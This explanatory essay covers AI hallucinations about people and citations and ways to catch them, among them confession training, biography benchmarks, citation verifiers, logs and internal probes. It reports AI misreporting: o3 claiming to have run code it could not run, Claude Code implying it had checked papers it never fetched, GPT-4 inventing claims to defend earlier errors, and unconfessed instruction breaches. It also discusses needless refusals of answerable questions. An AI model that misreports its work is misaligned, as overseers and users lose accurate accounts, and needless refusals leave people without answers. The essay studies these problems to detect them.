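OpenAI's *How confessions can keep language models honest* (2025) describes a method that leaves the model's answer unchanged and asks for a separate report on it. After the model replies, a system message asks which instructions the reply should have followed, whether it followed them, and where the model was uncertain. A separate model scores the report only for honesty. Admitting a fault never lowers the original answer's score, so the model gains nothing by hiding it.

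OpenAI trained a version of GPT-5 Thinking this way and tested it on tasks designed to provoke bad behaviour, including hallucination. One task was to write a letter whose sentences alternated between 12 and 18 words. The model labelled its sentences "(12)" and "(18)" without getting the counts right, then reported in its confession that it had failed.

On average, the model broke an instruction and failed to report it in 4.4% of all cases. The share of failures that went unreported depends on how often the model broke instructions. It would be one in ten if the model broke them in 44% of cases, and half if it broke them in 8.8%.

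OpenAI found that the model usually failed to confess because it hadn't realised it had made a mistake, or because the instructions were ambiguous. A confession would therefore suit a false claim like "I just finished the PDF", but would work poorly for a wrong finding that the model cannot recognise as wrong. The method also only exposes a false claim, so Ilves would benefit only if the sender saw the confession and cared. OpenAI describes the work as a small proof of concept.

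### What developers ask of their models

OpenAI's Model Spec sets out how its models should behave. As Kalai and colleagues summarise the December 2025 version, it ranks a correct answer above no answer, and no answer above a wrong one. They call this ranking vague. Penalties of 0.1 and 9 are both consistent with it, but under the penalty rule a model should answer whenever its confidence is above 9% with the first penalty, and only above 90% with the second.

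Anthropic's equivalent is its constitution for Claude. In the version published in January 2026, Anthropic asks Claude to acknowledge uncertainty or a lack of knowledge when relevant, and to convey no more confidence than it has. The constitution also lists honesty about what one did and didn't do among the habits of a good professional, which rules out claiming to have read an unopened file.

A model can still fall short of written rules like these. In 2025 the research lab Transluce observed OpenAI's o3 claiming to have run code on a 2021 MacBook Pro outside ChatGPT, which it could not do, according to chatainews' *Tendency to make up actions?* (2025). The rules also help only if a model can tell that it lacks knowledge. If a model mistook its guess about Ilves's findings for knowledge, its answer would comply with both documents as far as the model could tell.

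### Questions about people

OpenAI has an in-house test, called PersonQA, of what its models know about people. In the 2025 results reported by the same chatainews post, o1 hallucinated on 16% of the questions and o3-mini on 14.8%, but the newer o3 and o4-mini hallucinated on 33% and 48%. All four models are now old, and these results don't show how often their replacements hallucinate.

Martin Monperrus, a computer scientist at KTH in Stockholm, tested models by asking them for a "biography of Martin Monperrus" and counting the false statements himself (*MonperrusBench*, Monperrus 2026). He considers himself a fair stand-in for people who aren't famous, and he has no known namesakes to confuse the results.

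Of the 33 models in his full table, 13 made no errors, including GPT-5, GPT-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.5. The other 20 each made at least one, and the worst made at least ten. Two credited him with GenProg, a tool he did not create, and another with software that his former students had built without him. Several made up a doctoral thesis subject that was plausible for someone in software engineering. Grok 4 made nine errors, including giving him awards he never received.

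The error count doesn't show whether a model with a clean biography knew its subject or was careful. A model can avoid errors by writing very little. GPT-5-nano, one of the 13, wrote the shortest biography, while the model with the most errors wrote one eight times as long. GPT-5 advised the reader to check other sources, which Monperrus thinks is good practice. Qwen3-235B replied that there was no widely recognised figure of that name. Monperrus agrees, but the reply doesn't help anyone who wants to know about his work.

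Newer models were also not always more accurate. GPT-5 made no errors, GPT-5.1 made two and GPT-5.2 made none, while Gemini 2.0 Flash made none and the later Gemini 3 Pro made four. The test covered one person, with one biography per model, so some of this variation must be chance. None of these models is current.

Neither test shows that abstention training makes a model flag its uncertainty about a named person's work, because neither compares the same model with and without such training. The training experiments do make that comparison, but they used mathematics, general knowledge and questions with missing information, and did not set out to measure attributions to individuals. *Stick to What You Know* (2026) is slightly more relevant because it tests models on invented concepts. The version that refused most often in its tests of factual accuracy also identified far more of the unanswerable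 questions, but, like *PhantomBench*, the paper does not test familiar names with unfamiliar work. *Personal Data Accuracy in LLMs* calls the accuracy of personal data a "novel and overdue direction in privacy research", which suggests that few people have studied it.

Training has made models better at declining general questions, but any benefit for questions about individuals is an inference. Li and Gu's result makes that inference more plausible, since what a model learned from one arithmetic problem carried over to history. The SimpleQA results make it less plausible, because the trained models did worst on obscure facts, which include most people's publications.

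Training may help least with familiar names like Andrej Karpathy's, which suppressed Claude 3.5 Haiku's default refusal. Training only on unknown people and on famous people with famous work could even strengthen this effect, because recognizing the name would usually predict knowing the answer. Developers would need to include people like Ilves the radio presenter, and to reward the model for treating knowledge of the name and knowledge of the work separately.

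### Refusing too much

*Purging the Gray Zone* (2026) names two ways abstention training goes wrong: the model still hallucinates, or it declines questions it could have answered. Both can happen in the same system. *CalibraRL* (2026), a study of models that retrieve documents, found many wrong answers with a confidence above 0.8. It also found that the model responded "I don't know" to some questions it answered correctly in most of its other attempts.

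Needless refusals would affect little-known authors more than famous ones. *Graded Entity-Familiarity Readouts in Language Models* (2026) warns that a system that abstains when a name is unfamiliar will abstain more on little-known people and things. Such a chatbot might never mention Ilves's real 2019 paper to people who would want to read it. Attaching a warning to every statement about every author is no better, because it doesn't help readers decide which statements to check.

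The crudest remedy so far has been to block a person's name rather than train the model. In late 2024, ChatGPT users noticed that the chatbot stopped with an error message whenever it was about to write "David Mayer". They soon found other blocked names, including Brian Hood, Jonathan Turley and Jonathan Zittrain. ChatGPT had earlier falsely described Hood, an Australian mayor, as guilty in a bribery scandal he had helped to expose, and falsely accused Turley, an American law professor, of harassment, citing a newspaper article that didn't exist. OpenAI said that one of its tools had flagged Mayer's name by mistake, and ChatGPT was soon able to write it again.

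A filter like this amounts to an infinite penalty for a handful of names. It prevented further inventions about Turley, but it also blocked true statements about him and any statement about other people with his name. Zittrain, a Harvard law professor, wrote a well-known book about the future of the internet. A student who asked ChatGPT who wrote it would have got an error message, although models usually get this kind of attribution right.

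## Trials of checks: catching a false attribution before the author does

Models still write some false statements after training, so the people who use that writing need ways to find them before the author does. One way is to use a verifier, a separate program or model that checks claims against a source. Other checks examine the system that wrote the text: which files it opened, whether it gives the same answer twice, and what happens inside it as it writes.

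The table applies six checks, ordered roughly from least to most demanding, to the five forms of fabrication in Ilves's letter. It generously assumes that each check works as intended.

| Check | Invented follow-up | Invented quotation | False finding | "I just finished the PDF" | Empty praise |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Look up the work | Yes | No | No | No | No |
| Search the paper for the quotation | No | Yes | No | No | No |
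| Compare each claim with the full text | No | Yes | Yes | No | No |
| Read the system's log | No | No | No | Yes | Partly |
| Ask the model again | Often | Possibly | Unlikely | No | No |
| Read the model's internal activity | Often | Possibly | Unlikely | No | No |

The compliment gets past nearly everything, since it contains nothing false.

### Looking up the work

A lookup program extracts each reference from a text, splits it into fields such as title, authors and year, and searches databases for a matching record. It should find a record for Ilves's 2019 paper but none for "Rural Transit and the Unseen Patient".

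A web search can be enough to check a single title. In *Do Language Models Know When They're Hallucinating References?*, Agrawal, Suzgun and colleagues (2023) searched for the exact titles of computer-science works that GPT-4 had suggested, and treated a title with no results as invented. Four experts each checked 100 of the titles by hand. One agreed with the search every time, and the other three each agreed 99 times.

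Whole reference lists are harder to check. Badalova and Mayr (2026), in *Detecting Hallucinated and Suspicious Citations*, tested five free tools on 104 references, of which 33 were invented or had serious errors. RefChecker caught 32 of the 33 but also flagged 36 of the 71 sound references. HalluCiteChecker raised only 20 false alarms but missed 15 bad references. At best, about half of a tool's flags were correct, even though bad references made up nearly a third of the list. In an ordinary paper, where bad references are much rarer, most flags would be false alarms.

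Some of these mistakes occur because the tools misread references in PDFs, and others because the databases have gaps. HalluCiteChecker searches three collections that mostly cover computing and related sciences, so it could easily flag a genuine paper about a rural clinic.

A test that contains only fakes cannot show how often a tool wrongly flags genuine references. *Hallucination Detector*, a 2026 study of another tool, reports that the tool flagged 94 of 100 invented citations in published conference papers, mostly because the listed authors did not match any real record. The six it missed each resembled a real paper in both title and authors. The study included no genuine references, so a program that flagged every reference would have scored 100.

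A missing record is therefore a reason to look further. A second model searched the web for 75 references that the lookup in *How LLMs Cite and Why It Matters* had classed as hallucinated, and found that eight were real. *LLM hallucinations in the wild* could not match some references even in papers from before chatbots, so it counted only the increase above that earlier rate. This gives a fair estimate of the total but can't show whether a particular reference is fake. *Testing Our Foundations* (2026), a study of computing-education papers, had a second reviewer search databases, publishers' pages and the web for each doubtful reference. It counted a reference as hallucinated only if those searches failed and some of the reference's details were demonstrably false.

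### Searching for the quotation

To check a quotation, a program removes differences that don't matter, such as hyphens at line breaks, and then searches the source for the quoted words. The line about triage would fail this check.

It is less obvious how closely a quotation should have to match the paper. *HalluPeer* (Lin, Yao and colleagues, 2026) describes a human reviewer who accused a conference paper of contradicting itself and quoted two of its sentences as proof. One quotation had "minimax" where the paper has "maximax", a different strategy, and that error created the contradiction. The other thirteen words were right, so a program that accepted a 90% match would have passed the quotation.

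A program that required an exact match would have flagged the misquotation, but it would also have flagged a correct quotation, because the paper has a citation number in the middle of the sentence. A sensible compromise is to allow near matches but show the user every word that differs.

### Comparing each claim with the full text

Neither of these checks can catch the false finding about delayed buses, because the paper exists and the sentence doesn't quote it. A verifier has to read the paper to check the finding. *NLPCC 2026 Task 10* (2026) describes the problem as distinguishing direct support from overstatement and from text that is merely on the same topic.

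Counting the words a passage shares with a claim doesn't show whether the passage supports the claim. In a set of scientific claims that Goo, Kim and colleagues (2026) examined in *Evaluating and Guarding Citation Faithfulness in Agentic Scientific Synthesis*, passages that refuted a claim shared nearly as much vocabulary with it as passages that supported it.

*RefVerifier* (Mocan, Angermeir and Kreitz, 2026) presents a tool that checks the citations in a whole manuscript. The tool finds each sentence with a citation, looks up the cited work and downloads it. A language model then picks out the relevant passages and decides whether they support the sentence fully, partly or not at all, or whether there isn't enough information to tell. Checking a manuscript took a median of 11 minutes.

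The tool sometimes fails at each step. It obtained the full text for 57.6% of 992 references, and for only 35% of those in biomedicine, often because no free copy existed. About 93% of the downloads were the right paper. If that 93% holds in every field, the tool would get the right text about a third of the time for a health paper like Ilves's. When it had a full paper, its top three passages included the relevant one 68% of the time, compared with 98% for abstracts.

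On eight real manuscripts, the tool's verdicts matched a human's 71% of the time. In most of the disagreements, the tool rated a claim "partially supported" when the person rated it "supported". Such mistakes waste a reader's time but don't mark false claims as supported.

Fetching the cited paper helps most when the model hasn't already learned its contents. In *Auditing AI peer reviewers*, Zubeldia, Bolliet and colleagues (2026) planted errors in 15 astrophysics papers and 15 machine-learning papers, including 45 citation errors in each field. Some slightly changed a number from the cited work, and others reversed its conclusion. The researchers' own system, Skepthical, which has to read the cited papers, caught 46.7% of the citation errors in astrophysics, while none of the other eleven systems caught more than 26.7%.

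In machine learning, Skepthical caught 53.3% of the citation errors, and three systems that weren't required to fetch papers did about as well. Zubeldia and colleagues suggest that the models already knew much of the machine-learning literature. The models would presumably know far less about a paper with six citations. In astrophysics, fetching the papers may not explain Skepthical's whole lead, because it also combines models from three companies. It still missed more than half of the citation errors in that field.

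### Verifiers disagree with one another

Goo and colleagues ran five verifiers on the same AI-written answers. The verifiers flagged between about 3% and about 18% of citations as unsupported. In a closer comparison, three verifiers agreed well on which citations were sound, but when one flagged a citation, another passed it 60–80% of the time. Much of the range came from strict verifiers rejecting good citations. On claims that people had already labelled, the strictest verifier accepted only a quarter of the supported ones.

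Users can set a verifier's strictness by testing it on claims that people have judged unsupported. Suppose there are n such claims, and the user is willing to miss a share α of similar ones in future. They sort the claims by the verifier's score, from least to most supported, and find the claim in position

k = (n + 1)(1 − α), rounded up.

They then flag any new claim that scores no higher than this one. With 99 claims and α = 0.1, k is 90. On average, this rule catches at least 90% of new unsupported claims, even if the verifier is poor, as long as the new claims resemble the old ones.

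Goo and colleagues first set the threshold using easy cases, which paired a claim with an unrelated passage from the same paper. The same threshold caught only 37% of harder cases, in which the passage was on the right topic but did not support the claim. The sentence about delayed buses is a hard case. A threshold based on harder examples would restore the 90% catch rate but give people more flags to review.

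### Reading the log

The 2019 paper can't show whether the sender read the whole PDF, but the writing system's log might, if it lists every file and web page the system requested and what each request returned.

Zubeldia and colleagues gave Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, a long list of reviewing instructions and access to a preprint server from which it could fetch cited papers. They found from its logs that in the astrophysics runs it wrote and ran 21 Python scripts to check calculations but never fetched a cited paper. It still flagged some of the false citations, so a reader of its reviews could easily have assumed that it had looked up the papers.

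The log is also the only check that helps much with the compliment. It can reveal that the system never opened the work it was praising, although that wouldn't prove the praise false.

A log entry is weaker evidence that the system did read a paper, because the request may have returned a paywall notice or the wrong paper. The log should therefore record the title and length of what was returned. Even when a model has the right paper, it can invent details, as Claude Fable 5 did when describing a study to its author. Only whoever runs the system and people they share the log with can check it, and Ilves is unlikely to be one of them.

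### Asking the model again

A person with neither the log nor the paper can still check a reference by questioning the model. Agrawal and colleagues developed this check in 2023, drawing on how detectives interview witnesses separately and ask open questions. The checker can ask the model directly whether a paper exists, or indirectly by asking who wrote it in several independent sessions and comparing the answers. The model should name the same authors each time if it learned about the paper in training, but the names are more likely to vary if it made up the title.

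Direct and indirect questions were both tested on 1,000 titles that GPT-4 had generated, 46.8% of which were invented. The best direct question separated real titles from invented ones with a score of 0.887, where 0.5 is chance, and the indirect question scored 0.878. Combining the two worked better. GPT-4 is now old, and the titles were all in computer science.

The sessions should be independent because a model may produce false claims to support its earlier mistakes. In *How Language Model Hallucinations Can Snowball* (2023), GPT-4 gave 13 as a factor of 9,677 to justify an earlier wrong answer, but rejected that factor when asked about it separately. Zyskind's models also rejected most of their own exaggerations when they checked the cited papers separately.

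Consistency shows how strongly a model favours an answer, but it is a poor guide to whether the answer is true when the obvious answer is wrong. GPT-4 invented a book called *Introduction to Operations Research and Decision Making*, then in all three sessions named the same two authors, who had written a real book with a similar title.

The false finding in Ilves's letter would probably pass the check for the same reason. A model asked five times what happened when a clinic lost its evening buses might well answer each time that patients missed more appointments. The check could also reject Ilves's genuine paper, since a model may fail to produce the author's name if the title appeared only a few times in its training data.

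### Reading the model's internal activity

In *Real-Time Detection of Hallucinated Entities in Long-Form Generation*, Obeso, Arditi and colleagues (2025) used a detector, called a probe, to estimate the probability that a model is inventing a name, date or citation as it writes. For each word, the probe computes a weighted sum of the model's internal numbers and converts it into that probability. This takes almost no extra computing.

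Training the probes required thousands of answers with the invented details marked. The researchers had Claude 4 Sonnet search the web for each name, date and citation and label it as supported or not. A person who checked 50 of the labels agreed with 84% of them. In a separate test, the labelling method caught 80.6% of the planted errors and wrongly flagged 15.8% of the unchanged items. The probes were therefore trained and scored on imperfect labels.

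On long answers from Llama 3.3 70B, the simple probe scored 0.87, and a version that also slightly adjusts the model scored 0.90. Semantic entropy, a method related to consistency questioning that measures how much the meaning varies across repeated answers, scored 0.71.

A score of 0.90 still leaves many errors. When the researchers set the better probe to flag 10% of genuine items, it caught about 70% of the invented ones. They also had the model stop and abstain whenever the probe's reading was too high, but reducing errors meaningfully meant losing about half of the correct answers. They consider the method too unreliable for everyday use.

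A probe might flag the title of the invented follow-up in Ilves's letter, but it would be less likely to flag the false finding, because Ilves, the buses and the appointments are all real and only the relation between them is wrong. Obeso and colleagues acknowledge that their method doesn't target such errors, or contradictions of a document the user has supplied.

Normally only someone who runs the model can use a probe. However, probes also worked on text written by other models, usually scoring within 0.04 of their scores on their own model's text. Ilves could in principle run the letter through an open model and read the probe there, although a small model may have learned too little for the probe to tell true statements from false ones.

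### Planted errors in peer reviews

*HalluPeer* is the largest test of whether verifiers can catch false statements about a paper. Lin and colleagues collected 12,000 papers and about 38,000 human reviews of them from two machine-learning conferences. They counted a statement in a review as a hallucination if the paper contradicted it or did not support it, and excluded matters of opinion.

The researchers first listed 205 specific kinds of error, such as giving the wrong year for a cited work. Qwen3-32B, an open model, then rewrote sentences in the reviews to introduce these errors while keeping the reviewer's style. A second step discarded any rewrite that hadn't changed the meaning. Verifiers had to decide whether a whole review, or a single sentence, contained an error.

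Lin and colleagues report the Matthews correlation coefficient, which takes all four possible outcomes into account:

MCC = (TP × TN − FP × FN) / √[(TP + FP)(TP + FN)(TN + FP)(TN + FN)]

TP is the number of flawed reviews that the verifier flags, and FN is the number it misses. TN is the number of sound reviews it passes, and FP is the number it wrongly flags. A perfect verifier scores 1, and one that guesses at random scores about 0. For example, a verifier that flags 56 of 100 flawed reviews and 53 of 100 sound ones scores 0.03.

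None of the four off-the-shelf verifiers scored higher than that on whole reviews. They had been trained on short passages and general text, but a claim in a review may depend on several parts of a long technical paper.

| Verifier | Whole reviews (MCC) | Single sentences (MCC) |
|---|---|---|
| Best off-the-shelf verifier | 0.03 | 0.26 |
| GPT-5.2 with a prompt | 0.21 | 0.56 |
| Best retrieval-based prompt | 0.24 | 0.61 |
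| Qwen3-32B after fine-tuning | 0.81 | 0.87 |

The best retrieval-based prompt gave Qwen3-32B worked examples, along with passages from the paper that shared words with the review. With this prompt, the model judged 82% of single sentences correctly, but it did much worse when it had to find an error in a whole review.

Fine-tuning on reviews with planted errors greatly improved results. Even a model with three billion parameters scored 0.69 on whole reviews. Qwen3-32B was both fine-tuned and used to write the planted errors, but learning to recognise its own style is unlikely to explain most of its improvement, because the fine-tuned version's results hardly changed when two other models planted the errors.

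### When false claims are rare

About half of the reviews in that test contained an error. Errors are much less common in practice, so false alarms can outnumber correct flags, as in the example of authors who reject true statements they dislike.

Suppose 2% of the claims in a set of AI-written summaries are false. A verifier catches 90% of the false claims and wrongly flags 5% of the true ones. Out of 1,000 claims, 20 are false and the verifier catches 18 of them. It also flags 49 of the 980 true claims. Only 18 of its 67 flags, or about 27%, are correct.

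Catching every false claim would raise that share only to 29%, while cutting the false-alarm rate from 5% to 1% would raise it to about 65%. When errors are rare, people choosing a verifier should therefore give more weight to how often it flags true claims than to the last few errors it misses.

For Lin and colleagues' test on real errors, two experts compared 1,161 human reviews from NeurIPS 2024 with the papers and found 20 hallucinations, a rate of about 1.7%. The fine-tuned Qwen3-32B flagged all 20 but also 252 other reviews, so only 7% of its flags were right. Claude Opus 4.7, prompted without fine-tuning, found 17 and raised three false alarms. With only 20 errors to find, its true catch rate could be well above or below 85%. An editor would still much rather check Claude's 20 flags than Qwen's 272, so Qwen's high scores on planted errors are a poor guide to its usefulness.

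Lin and colleagues also ran a fine-tuned detector on a larger collection of real reviews and confirmed 11 of the 200 flags they inspected. Some of the false alarms came from reviewers quoting exaggerated claims in the paper itself. If Ilves's abstract had called the rise among older patients "dramatic" and a reviewer had repeated the word, a verifier might have compared it with the 58 patients in the results and attributed the exaggeration to the reviewer. To avoid this, a verifier has to check who made the claim first, as well as whether the evidence supports it.

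### Asking the author

An author could settle many of these cases quickly. Before publishing, a writer could send Ilves the sentence about delayed buses and ask whether the paper found that. Ars Technica could have sent Shambaugh the quotations attributed to his blog.

Questions to an author should be narrow, because authors have an interest in the answer. An author can support an answer to "Did you write this sentence?" or "Did you report this result?" by pointing to a passage, but may take "Is this summary fair?" as a chance to object to criticism. Anonymous peer reviewers can't easily ask the author anything, so the author usually corrects them in a reply after the review arrives.

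Each request also takes the author's time, and the author gets little in return if the claim is true. Suppose an answer takes 15 minutes and each of the roughly 7 million scholarly publications in a year cites 40 works. Asking about every citation would require 280 million requests and 70 million hours of work, or about 40,000 people working full time. A researcher whose work attracts 2,000 citations a year would spend 500 hours answering. Chatbot conversations would add many more requests.

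In the example with 1,000 claims, using a verifier first would reduce the number of questions sent to authors from 1,000 to 67. However, 49 of those questions would be about true claims, and the verifier would miss two false ones.

The burden would fall mainly on famous authors. Ilves would have needed only an hour and a half to answer one question for each of the six papers that cite the 2019 study. Asking the author is therefore most practical for obscure work, where models also make the most mistakes and verifiers may struggle to get the text. But the author must still be reachable, and the contact details on Ilves's old university page disappeared along with the PDF.
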